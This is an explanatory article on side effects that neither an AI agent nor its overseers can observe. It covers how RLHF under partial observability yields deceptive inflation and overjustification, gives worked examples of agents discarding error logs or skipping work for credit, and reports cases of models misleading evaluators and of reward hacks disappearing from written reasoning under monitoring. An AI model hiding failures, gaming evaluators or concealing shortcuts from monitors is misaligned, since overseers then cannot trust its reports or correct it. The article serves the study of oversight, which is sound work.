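# Side effects that neither an AI agent nor its human overseers can observe

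## What is a side effect that neither the agent nor its overseers can see?

In AI research, a side effect is an unwanted change to the world that an agent causes while carrying out a task and that is not part of the task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives a standard example, in which a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because its objective includes no penalty for doing so. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the others, so an agent that optimises it may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. A designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase but cannot list in advance everything in a building that a robot might damage.

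Deployed machines have caused many side effects. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, describe a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house. They collect such incidents from news articles and scientific reports in a public repository, Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects*, which can therefore include only harms that somebody noticed. Unnoticed harms are also harder to prevent, because a common remedy for side effects is to have people point them out to the agent.

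### Agents, returns and a cleaning robot

An agent is a system that acts step by step in some environment. The state is the complete condition of that environment at one moment, including the parts that nobody is looking at. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and an episode is one run of the task from start to finish. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, write the reward as a function R that gives each state a number for how good it is. The return of an episode is the total of its rewards:

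G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … + γᵀR(s_T)

Here s₀ to s_T are the states the episode passes through, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. A policy's score, J, is the average return of the episodes it produces. The rewards reflect the true values of the evaluator, the person whose judgments train the agent. If the agent poisons somebody during an episode, the return is low even if the evaluator never finds out.

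Researchers can build that gap between true and visible reward into an experiment. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) gave small simulated agents a visible reward and scored them on a second function that they never saw. In one simulated world, an agent has to push a box aside to reach its goal. Pushing the box against a wall lowers the hidden score by 5 points and pushing it into a corner lowers it by 10, but neither changes the visible reward. The designers wrote the hidden score, so they could tell when an agent had done damage. Outside the laboratory, as Leike and colleagues note, such a function exists only implicitly, in the behaviour people want, and neither the agent nor the designer can look it up.

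For example, a cleaning robot can use either of two solvents. Both get the floor clean, which is worth 5. Solvent A leaves streaks, which cause a harm of 1. Solvent B leaves no streaks but gives off a colourless vapour, which causes a harm of 10 to the people who breathe it.

| | Solvent A | Solvent B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean floor | +5 | +5 |
| Streaks | −1 | 0 |
| Vapour | 0 | −10 |
| True return | 4 | −5 |

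Neither the robot's sensors nor the supervisor detects the vapour. Solvent B is the better product based on everything that the robot or the supervisor can perceive.

### How people teach an agent what to avoid

An agent can infer a cost for side effects from human feedback when nobody has written one down. Such a cost is a learned penalty. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, set out the method in three steps. The agent collects feedback on its actions, for instance approvals, corrections or demonstrations of a safe way to do the job. It then fits a model that predicts the penalty in situations nobody has judged. Finally it plans again with the predicted penalty included. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, combine the two parts in a weighted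 sum:

R(s, a) = θ₁R_T(s, a) + θ₂R̂_N(s, a)

R_T is the task reward for doing action a in state s, R̂_N is the learned penalty, and the weights θ₁ and θ₂ set how much each matters. For this method, Anand and Saisubramanian make the strong assumption that human feedback is immediate and accurate whenever it comes, and that the human knows the true pattern of side effects but the agent doesn't. In the solvent B example, the human doesn't know about the vapour, so the assumption about the human's knowledge fails.

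Today's language models mostly learn from a different kind of judgment, the comparison of two pieces of behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought this approach to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error to collect reward. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and said which clip was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained to maximise the predicted reward. People had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the same two stages, fitting a reward model to comparisons and then optimising a policy against it, as the standard framework for language models, usually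 abbreviated as RLHF.

The theory needs a model of how an evaluator chooses. In the usual one, she prefers episode 1 to episode 2 with probability

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(β(G₁ − G₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If the returns are equal, the evaluator picks at random, and the larger the difference, the more reliably she picks the episode with the higher return. The positive number β measures how strongly her choices depend on the returns. Suppose an evaluator knew all about the vapour. The returns of the two solvents differ by 4 − (−5) = 9, so with β = 1 she would choose solvent A about 99.99% of the time. With β = 0.1, her choices would be much noisier, and she would choose it about 71% of the time.

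In training, the learner applies this formula in reverse, working out the difference in return between two episodes from how often people choose one over the other. Liu and colleagues point out that the learner can recover only differences this way, since returns of 4 and −5 predict exactly the same choices as returns of 104 and 95. That does little harm, because adding a constant to every return leaves the best policy unchanged. Lang and colleagues restate an earlier proof that, under this model of choice, a learner with unlimited comparisons can find the best policy. The proof requires evaluators who see the full sequence of states in each episode.

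### Who can observe the harm

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines "observable" separately for an agent and for the people who train it. A fact is observable for the agent if the agent has direct access to it when it decides, and latent otherwise. The trainers have their own observable and latent facts. This gives four cases, since a fact can be observable for both, only for the agent, only for the trainers, or for neither.

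The agent and its overseer may both see the harm. For example, if a robot breaks a vase in view of its camera and its supervisor, the supervisor only has to object.

The harm may be visible only to the agent. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot whose depth cameras and force sensors reveal a partly collapsed shelf bracket. A fast grasp would topple the stack. The floor operator cannot read the sensors and puts the chance of such a hazard at 30%. The grasp is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, so she estimates its value at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would allow it. The robot could ask her to step in, with a penalty of 100 for asking. But unless she takes the question itself as a warning, she will still trust her estimate, so the robot does not ask and the stack falls. If both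 understood a question to mean "hazard", asking would be worth the penalty and she would stop the grasp. Training causes further problems when the agent sees more than its evaluators do. Lang and colleagues name two: deceptive inflation, in which a policy looks better than it is, and overjustification, in which it gives up real value to make a good impression.

Other harms are visible only to the overseers. In the 2022 paper by Saisubramanian and colleagues, a robot pushes a box across a room as fast as it can and dirties a rug on the way, because its model of the task doesn't include the effect of boxes on rugs. The robot may never observe the dirt, only the penalty that a person assigns. Feedback can still work if the robot can recognise the circumstances that cause the harm. In the simulated version of this task, the robot's description of each state included the type of surface under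 the box, and the paper reports a significant reduction in side effects after 500 randomly chosen queries, whether people gave exact penalties or simply disapproved of every harmful action.

In the remaining case, neither the agent nor its overseers observe the harm, as with solvent B. The robot can tell which solvent it is using, so it could learn to avoid B if anyone objected to the vapour, but nobody objects because nobody knows about it. The robot is not hiding anything either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, separates misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, from mistakes, in which it does not know that harm will follow. Its example of a mistake is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance. The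 paper leaves mistakes out of its scope because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, should make severe harm from them unlikely. That is reasonable for a burnt-out power line, since people notice the blackout, but testing would reveal the vapour only if somebody thought to bring an instrument that detects it.

An agent can still know about something it doesn't observe, however. Friedl and colleagues describe a weather-reporting AI that receives temperature, rainfall and wind speed but no measurement of sunshine. Sunshine is latent for the system, but it affects the other measurements, so the system can make a good guess about it. Similarly, a robot that had learned some chemistry might infer the vapour from the ingredients on the label. People could then try to find out what it had inferred by asking it, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. In the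 basic version of the robot example, the robot has nothing to infer the vapour from.

### Three ways to miss a harm

Robot and supervisor may fail to register a harm for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

In the simplest case, no sensor detects the harm. A robot with a camera but no gas detector receives the same input whether or not the air is dangerous. If the gas has no smell, the robot's supervisor can't detect the danger either, and both need a new source of information to do so.

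A sensor helps an agent only if the agent's internal description of its situation includes what the sensor measures. Suppose an engineer fits a gas detector, but the robot's description of a room consists only of its own position, the dirt on the floor and the amount of solvent left. The reading then makes no difference to what the robot does, and the robot treats a room with clean air and a room full of vapour as the same situation, which is called aliasing. The vapour is an unrepresented feature, so the engineer also has to add it to the robot's description.

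Finally, the agent or its overseers may perceive the harm without anyone recognising it as bad. The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues mentions a robot that observes the scratch it has made on a wall but has no information that people mind scratches. Feedback is well suited to supplying that information. Human overseers can have a similar problem. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its laser range measurements straight to a human operator, who receives every point but cannot interpret them. More data would not help such an operator, who needs someone or something to interpret it.

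### Harms seen late and harms never seen

Much of the work on learned penalties deals with harms that appear immediately. Anand and Saisubramanian define side effects as "immediate, undesired, unmodeled effects", and the feedback method in the 2022 paper by Saisubramanian and colleagues covers only effects that appear directly after an action. The definition makes the learning problem manageable, because each complaint can be traced to the action just before it. It also leaves out harms that build up slowly, such as the effects on human health and the climate cited in the survey.

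A latent fact can become observable later. Friedl and colleagues recall that astronomers inferred Neptune's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet stayed latent for all of them until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846. The effects of solvent B could also become observable. If the cleaning staff develop headaches after a month, the supervisor can start to object, but she first has to trace the headaches back through a month of cleaning to the solvent.

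The vapour might instead raise the staff's risk of a common illness by an amount too small for anyone to detect. The loss of 10 would still occur in every episode, but no action available to the robot would ever reveal it. Such a loss is a never-observable reward ("reward" includes losses). During training, nobody can distinguish it from a harm that will be discovered later, because the feedback contains no trace of the vapour in either case. Waiting or keeping good records can help only if the harm eventually becomes observable.

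### The place of observability in research on side effects

The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues classifies negative side effects by severity, reversibility, avoidability, frequency, stochasticity (whether the effect follows every time or only with some probability), exclusivity (whether it stops the agent from finishing its task) and observability (full, partial or unobserved). In these terms, the vapour is avoidable, because solvent A is on the shelf. It follows every use of solvent B, does not interfere with the cleaning, and is unobserved.

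In this taxonomy, an effect is observable if the agent can observe it. The taxonomy has no property for whether the people who give the feedback can see the effect, so the rug and the vapour may both count as unobserved, although a supervisor can teach the robot about the rug and not about the vapour. Five of the ten methods that the survey compares apply only to effects the agent can observe. The survey lists the other five as applying whether or not the agent can observe the effect. This somewhat overstates where two of them apply, because the text adds that these two, which measure how far an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals, need the agent's description of the state to be rich enough to calculate the change. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) similarly argues that measures of an agent's overall impact are hard to apply to advanced agents, because the measures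 require observable states and such agents work in open-ended environments that nobody can observe in full.

The survey lists partially observable settings among its open questions. An agent that sees only part of the state must act on a belief, which is a set of probabilities over the states it might be in. When a person objects to an action, the agent can link the objection only to that belief. The same belief may cover both a room where the action is harmless and a room where it does damage, so a person may approve of the action one day and object to it the next. How cautious the agent becomes depends on how it combines these responses. This problem arises only if a person sees the damage and objects.

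## What does an agent learn from evaluators who see only part of what it did?

The proof that a learner with unlimited comparisons can find the best policy assumes that the evaluator sees every state of every episode. Lang and colleagues dropped only this assumption. They found that ordinary training produces the policy that looks best to the evaluator. If a different policy is truly the best, the trained policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

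### Judging an episode from a partial view

The agent in this model sees the whole state at every step. The evaluator sees only an observation, and different states can produce the same observation. At the end of an episode she has a sequence of observations, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. The belief is a set of probabilities over the possible episodes, and the model does not require it to be sensible. She then averages the true returns of those episodes, weighted by her belief. If an episode e produces the observations O(e), its apparent return is

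G_obs(e) = Σ B(e′ | O(e)) × G(e′)

The sum runs over all possible episodes e′, and B(e′ | O(e)) is the probability she gives to e′ after seeing O(e). Her values are correct, since she uses the true return function G, but she applies it to what she believes happened. When she compares two episodes, she follows the choice formula given earlier, with apparent returns in place of true ones.

For example, after the cleaning robot uses solvent B, its supervisor sees a clean floor without streaks. If she gives probability q to a harmful vapour, solvent B's apparent return is 5 − 10q. Solvent A's is 4, provided she suspects it of nothing worse than streaks. She therefore favours solvent A if q is above 0.1. If she never considers a vapour, q is 0 and solvent B looks better by 1. With β = 1, she then prefers solvent B 73% of the time.

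### Why training maximises apparent return

Ordinary RLHF treats each choice as the judgment of somebody who saw everything. If the evaluator prefers episode 1 to episode 2 with frequency P, the learner solves the choice formula for the difference in return:

G₁ − G₂ = (1/β) × ln(P / (1 − P))

For the two solvents, ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1, so the learner estimates that solvent B is better by 1, when solvent A is actually better by 9. Repeating the calculation for every pair gives the apparent return of every episode, up to a constant. Training on the result then maximises J_obs, a policy's average apparent return, instead of its average true return J. This is Proposition 4.1 of the paper. More comparisons would not help, because the proposition already assumes an unlimited number of them.

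The derivation requires each state to always produce the same observation. If chance affects what the evaluator sees, each choice frequency is an average over several possible views, and its logarithm no longer recovers the average apparent return. Lang and colleagues extend the result to direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

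### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can err in two directions. The overestimation error of an episode is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short:

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

For any one episode, at least one of the overestimation and underestimation errors is zero. A policy π can produce episodes with either error, so it has an average overestimation error E⁺(π) and an average underestimation error E⁻(π). Lang and colleagues compare the trained policy π with a reference policy, which in their results is the truly best policy, π*.

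The trained policy π shows deceptive inflation if E⁺(π) > E⁺(π*) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π*). This means the evaluator overestimates π more than she would overestimate the best policy, π*, and π also looks better to her than π* would. These two conditions formalise a definition from philosophy, which describes deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth.

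A policy π shows overjustification if the evaluator underestimates it less than π*, which is good in itself, but its true return is lower: E⁻(π) < E⁻(π*) and J(π) < J(π*). Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. If the student spends the whole hour on the past week instead, the adviser is better informed but the project is worse off.

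In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author of the paper, used housework to illustrate both failures to the podcast host Filan. As a child who had to clean the house but wanted to play, Emmons could sweep dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. He could also carry the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents would see him working. This is overjustification, because the detour would slow the cleaning and get in the way of the television.

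Neither definition depends on what the agent knows or intends. Emmons said this was deliberate. If an agent learns by trial and error to behave in a way that gives people false beliefs and earns it better ratings, that behaviour counts as deceptive even if the agent has no model of what people believe. "Deceptive" is therefore a weaker word here than in ordinary speech.

The choice of reference policy also affects what counts as deceptive. Emmons and his co-authors compared a robot that does nothing with one that reads the phone book aloud. People know more names after listening to the second robot, but it would be odd to call the first one deceptive for keeping quiet. Measuring errors in the return excludes facts that nobody cares about, and using the best policy as the reference means that an agent need not teach people as much as it can. Filan pointed out that an agent can therefore give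 people false beliefs without meeting the definition, as long as the best policy would mislead them at least as much.

### The theorem and its proof

According to Theorem 4.5 of the paper, if training produces a policy π that is not truly the best, and the best policy π* does not have the highest apparent return, then π must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

The proof takes a few lines. For any episode, the apparent return minus the true return equals E⁺ − E⁻, because one of the two errors is zero and the other is the size of the gap. Averaging over a policy's episodes gives

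J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

The trained policy looks better than the best one and is worse, so both brackets in the next line are positive:

[J_obs(π) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π)] > 0

Regrouping the terms by policy and substituting the first equation for each gives

[E⁺(π) − E⁺(π*)] + [E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π)] > 0

At least one of these brackets must be positive. If the first is positive, the evaluator overestimates π more than π*, and since π also looks better to her, this is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, she underestimates π less than π*, and since π is also worse, this is overjustification.

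Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an inequality. They define a policy's evaluation error as J_obs − J and note that the error of π must exceed that of π* by at least the true return that π loses. If π's true return is 10 lower, the evaluator can score it at least as high as π* only if its evaluation error is at least 10 higher. Their version holds for any rule that scores what the evaluator sees, so she need not form beliefs.

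The proof also does not use RLHF, which appears only in the earlier step showing that training maximises apparent return. Emmons suggested to Filan that the same trade-off would arise in any process that selects for how good people believe the outcome is. Filan added that no agent needs to pursue this goal. If a company builds several systems and keeps the one that looks best, the theorem applies to its choice.

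### An agent that hides its errors

Lang and colleagues give two small examples in which an agent installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. In Example A, the agent first installs drivers for a graphics card, which earns it 1 point. It may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on the card. It earns 10 points if it succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. Emmons explained to Filan that a failed attempt may break something else on the computer, so the penalty represents a side effect.

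The agent can stop after installing the drivers, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try to install it with a command that discards error messages. A successful CUDA installation appears in the log either way. A hidden failure has a reward r lower than a visible one, because the evaluator dislikes concealment, and it leaves exactly the same log as stopping after the drivers. Her suspicion is the probability she assigns to a hidden failure when she sees that log.

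Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time, that r = 1 and that her suspicion is 0.5. A log that ends with the drivers then has an apparent return of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. An openly reported failure has a return of 1 − 5 = −4. A hidden failure looks better than an admitted one, although it is worse by 1. The averages for the three policies are:

| Policy after the drivers | True return | Apparent return | Overestimation | Underestimation |
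|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attempt, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |

Training selects the policy that hides errors. This policy is 0.5 worse than honest logging but looks 1 better to the evaluator. The evaluator overestimates it by 1.5, so it is a case of deceptive inflation. This also fits Li and colleagues' inequality, because the loss of 0.5 is smaller than the 1.5 rise in evaluation error.

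Training would select honest logging if the evaluator were suspicious enough. It favors hiding as long as she rates a short log above an open failure, which she does when her suspicion that the short log conceals a failure is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, she must be more than 83% sure of concealment before honest logging does better. If she disliked concealment more, with r = 5, the threshold would fall to 50%.

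### An agent that works to clear itself of suspicion

A suspicious evaluator causes a different problem when the installation is unlikely to succeed. Suppose the chance of success is 0.1 and her suspicion is 0.9. Attempting the installation is no longer worthwhile, because its average return is 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5, while stopping after the drivers returns 1. But when the agent stops, the evaluator is 90% sure that it has hidden a failure.

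| Policy after the drivers | True return | Apparent return | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt, log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attempt, hide errors | −3.4 | −2.86 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Stop | 1 | −4.4 | 0 | 5.4 |

Training now selects an open installation attempt, which fails nine times out of ten and causes the side effect the evaluator feared. The agent takes this risk so that the evaluator can see from the log that it was not concealing a failed installation, which is an example of overjustification. She now has no false beliefs about what the agent did, and her underestimation falls from 5.4 to 0, but true return falls by 3.5.

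Lowering her suspicion would not lead to the right policy either. Attempting the installation and hiding errors always looks better to her than stopping, because a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping and a success leaves a better one. Stopping is the best policy when the chance of success is below one third, the point at which an attempt becomes worthwhile. But unless that chance is zero, ordinary RLHF cannot find this policy at any level of suspicion. It selects hidden attempts when her suspicion is below 5/(5 + r) and open attempts when it is above.

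Filan described overjustification as a downside of worrying about deception, and Emmons agreed that it can be. They also saw a benefit. The pressure that rewards an agent for hiding failures also rewards it for showing people what it has done well, and that information may be useful to whoever designs the next agent. Filan compared overjustification to costly signalling in economics, where people give something up to demonstrate a quality they really have. Emmons noted that overjustification differs because the agent gets the better rating while the person bears the loss.

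### Verbose logs and skipped work

In Example B, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical computing. The default log reports only errors, so a successful installation leaves the same log as skipping NumPy. A verbose log would show that the installation succeeded, but it annoys the evaluator, which subtracts r from the value. Once Python is installed, a successful NumPy installation with the default log adds 5, and a failed one subtracts 1. The table gives the average values for r = 1 and a success rate of 0.5. "Trust" is the probability the evaluator gives to a successful installation when the log does not mention NumPy.

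| Policy after Python | True value | Apparent value, trust 0.9 | Apparent value, trust 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The agent learns to skip the work and still receives credit for it when the evaluator's trust is above (p(6 − r) − 1)/5, where p is the success rate. This threshold is 0.3 here. Below it, the agent learns to give her excessive proof instead. Quiet installation is the best policy, but it never has the highest apparent value, because skipping produces the same log without risking a visible failure.

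At a trust of 0.9, skipping NumPy counts as both deceptive inflation and overjustification. It is deceptive inflation because the evaluator overestimates it by 4.5. It is also overjustification because she underestimates quiet installation by 0.25 on average but does not underestimate skipping at all. The second label fits the arithmetic better than the behaviour, since the agent has justified nothing.

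### The simulations

Lang and colleagues ran both examples with a simulated evaluator. They held the success rate at 0.5 and varied the evaluator's beliefs and the penalty r. For each setting, they computed how often the evaluator would choose each episode over every other, fitted rewards to those frequencies, and calculated the best policy for the fitted rewards.

In Example A, the simulated agent switched between hiding errors and logging them exactly where the formula predicted. In Example B, theory and simulation agreed except at four settings, where the formula predicted that the agent would skip NumPy but the simulated agent installed it with a verbose log. These exceptions may have occurred because the theory lets the learner assign any return to a whole episode, while the program had to build each return by adding up rewards for single states. The apparent returns can be written as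 such sums in Example A but not in Example B.

In the simulations, a fitted reward model behaved as the algebra predicts. The simulations involved no people or language models, so they are not evidence of how often either failure occurs in real training.

### Can an evaluator choose the right amount of suspicion?

In Example A with a success rate of 0.5, an evaluator who assumes the worst about every short log gets an honest agent. Emmons told Filan that he and his co-authors had considered this idea, which they called choosing the belief strategically. Too much trust encourages the agent to conceal what it did, but an evaluator who is too suspicious makes it spend its time proving that it did nothing wrong.

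The problem would disappear if the evaluator's beliefs were accurate for each policy separately. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J when she knows exactly which policy produced the episode, knows how the environment works and reasons perfectly. If she knew that the agent always hides its errors, the correct suspicion would be 1, and she would read every short log as a failure and rate the policy at its true value of 3. If she knew that the agent always stops, the correct suspicion would be 0, and she would read the same log as harmless and rate the policy at its true value of 1. An evaluator who does not know the policy has to apply the same suspicion to both, and her ratings influence which policy she ends up with.

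The evaluator might also stop relying on beliefs and look for another way of choosing that leads to good results. Lang and colleagues show that sometimes no such way exists. In their example, an agent has three options, a, b and c, and c is the best. When the agent tries c, it occasionally ends up with a instead, and the evaluator can't tell the outcomes of b and c apart. If her choices favour the outcome that looks like b or c, the agent picks b, because b produces it every time and c doesn't. If they favour a, the agent picks a. If they favour neither, it has no reason to prefer c. Changing her choices therefore isn't enough to solve the problem, though a training method that accounted for what she can't see could sometimes do better.

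Checking for inflated ratings would not reliably reveal a bad policy either. In another example, there are four options in two pairs, and the evaluator cannot tell the options within a pair apart. The first pair contains the best option, worth 10, and a disaster worth −100. The second contains options worth 5 and 4. If the evaluator considers both options in a pair equally likely, it rates the first pair at −45 and the second at 4.5. If the option worth 4 sometimes goes wrong and causes the disaster, training selects the option worth 5. The evaluator rates this policy slightly too low, but the policy gives up half of the available value.

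### How realistic is the evaluator?

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not calculate expected returns or choose according to the sigmoid formula. They reply that the assumption is optimistic, and that they expect practical problems to be at least as bad. As Filan explained, it is optimistic because the formula lets a learner tell from the frequency of a person's choices exactly how much more she values one outcome than another. The agent goes wrong even with this information, which is more than anyone could expect to learn from real people.

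This is a good reply to anyone who hopes that the two failures arise from assuming people judge poorly. But the numbers don't transfer to real evaluators, because the 83% threshold holds only for an evaluator who weighs outcomes exactly as the formula requires. Real evaluators also have biases unrelated to what they can see, such as a liking for confident prose. Training would then maximise something other than apparent return as the model defines it, and the theorem would not describe the result.

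Lang and colleagues state a second limitation, which is that nobody forms probabilities over complete histories of a complex environment. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these probabilities with beliefs about features, the general properties of an episode that a person cares about. The evaluator multiplies the extent to which she believes each feature is present by how much she values it, then adds the results. For instance, after the robot uses solvent B, she believes that the floor is clean (+5) and that there is no vapour (0), so her total is 5. In fact the floor is clean but there is vapour (−10), so the correct total is −5. This version also covers people who see everything but cannot judge it, such as someone who can read every line of a mathematical proof but cannot tell whether it is correct.

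The model also leaves out what happens after the episode. *RLHS* (2025), a paper on training with simulated hindsight, raises this objection because a user may act on what an AI system tells them and suffer the consequences later. The formulas could cover this if the episode were long enough to include those consequences. But an evaluator who gives her judgment before they occur would have to predict the later harm, and she would have even less evidence on which to base her belief.

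The agent in the model also doesn't talk to its evaluator. Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment. They set aside agents that report on their own work, such as a system that manages someone's assets and tells the owner they are growing when they are not. Language models routinely describe their own work, so the assumption leaves out a direct way of influencing what evaluators believe.

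Finally, the model assumes that the agent sees the whole state, whereas the cleaning robot cannot detect the vapour. Emmons told Filan that he was considering the case where both sides see only part of the world. The theorem's proof does not need the agent to see everything, because it compares any two policies, including those that respond only to what the agent can detect. Even in Example A, the agent decides to discard error messages before it knows whether there will be any. The theorem therefore covers the robot, provided the learner has access to what the supervisor saw. Switching from solvent A to solvent B raises the apparent return from 4 to 5 and the overestimation from 0 to 10. By the paper's definition this is deceptive inflation, although the robot knows no more about the vapour than its supervisor does.

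## Do trained models exploit what evaluators cannot see?

Several trained systems have learned behaviour that looked better to their evaluators than it was. In nearly every documented case, the agent could observe the problem and the evaluator could not. Most of these agents failed at the task or cheated at it, so the harm was not strictly a side effect. The cases are still relevant because training rewards behaviour that looks good, whether the evaluator has missed a botched task or a damaged room.

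### A robot hand and persuasive wrong answers

OpenAI's post *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describes an early case from the video-clip experiments of Christiano and colleagues, in which a robot hand had to grasp a ball. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to hold the ball. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. A simulated robot normally receives the positions of its joints and of nearby objects, so the agent could probably observe this failure even though the evaluator could not.

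In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured a similar effect. They trained language models with rewards that stood in for human approval, on questions about long passages and on programming problems. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, and the researchers compared their judgments with the known solutions. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted (the false positive rate) rose by 24.1 percentage points for the passages and 18.3 for the programs.

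The trained models supported wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the few tests a person was likely to try. This is deceptive inflation relative to the starting model.

It is less clear who could see the errors. The evaluators had the answers in front of them but too little time to check them. The model may have internally registered that an answer was wrong, in which case only the model could see the error. Otherwise, neither the model nor the evaluators could see it, and training still made the wrong answer more convincing. We can't tell from the evaluators' verdicts which of these happened.

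### Shortcuts that disappear from the written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers can read it, often with a second model as a monitor. This helps overseers catch reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward through a shortcut that does not accomplish what the designers wanted. For example, a model may write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. This may be obvious from the model's reasoning even when it is hard to spot in the finished code.

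The reasoning sometimes includes guesses about what a checker will notice. In an example from OpenAI, a model has instructions not to use code for intermediate calculations. It considers using code anyway and whether anyone would know, then obeys because it expects the code to be visible. In another example, a model working on an impossible coding task considers whether hidden tests will run after it submits its answer. Both models consider facts that are visible to them but perhaps not to the checker. These excerpts show that models can reason this way, but not how often they act on it.

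In the Google post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run that affected the model's written reasoning. A penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to that reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, analyses a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, the frequency of terms related to hacking fell by 61%, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

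A rough calculation shows how misleading the model's wording had become. Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, which is plausible but not certain. For every 100 hacks at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and did not mention about 11. At the end there would be 126 hacks, of which it mentioned about 80 and did not mention about 46. Unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen by only a tenth. An overseer who counted hacking terms would have wrongly concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

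Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty could no longer be based on the model's reasoning. There, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first run. The comparison does not show that the penalty also caused the 26% rise, since models may find more shortcuts as training goes on anyway. It involves only two runs, one of them small, but it isolates the effect of the penalty better than a single case could. The agent had access to its own shortcuts, while the mechanism that judged its reasoning missed those it did not mention, so this is a harm visible only to the agent. Google could count the unmentioned hacks because it also had the solutions themselves as evidence.

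Google gives this result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. But reasoning can become misleading even when it is not penalised. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an attempt to reproduce, with openly available models and tools, an earlier experiment in which models learned to cheat during training. The models cheated consistently across a range of settings. In training runs with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its original behaviour, the models learned to cheat while their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem.

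One possible explanation is that the KL penalty applies to every word the model writes. The reward for cheating outweighs the penalty for changing the final answer. Changing the reasoning earns no such reward, so the reasoning stays close to what the original model would have written, which is an honest attempt at the problem. If this is right, concealment was not a goal of the training, but an overseer who read only the reasoning would still have missed the cheating.

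The same experiments also give a reason not to treat a model's written reasoning as a simple measure of how dangerous it is. Cheating sometimes led to severe misbehaviour on other tests, an effect known as emergent misalignment. There was more emergent misalignment in the runs without the KL penalty than in those with misleading reasoning.

How well a model can control what appears in its written reasoning also matters. Cheng points out that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro was very good at this, and that nobody knew when it was released because the benchmark that measures the ability did not yet exist. The ability is not evidence that the model left anything out, but overseers had been relying on its written reasoning without knowing how easily the model could alter it.

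### How a monitor can select for the violations it misses

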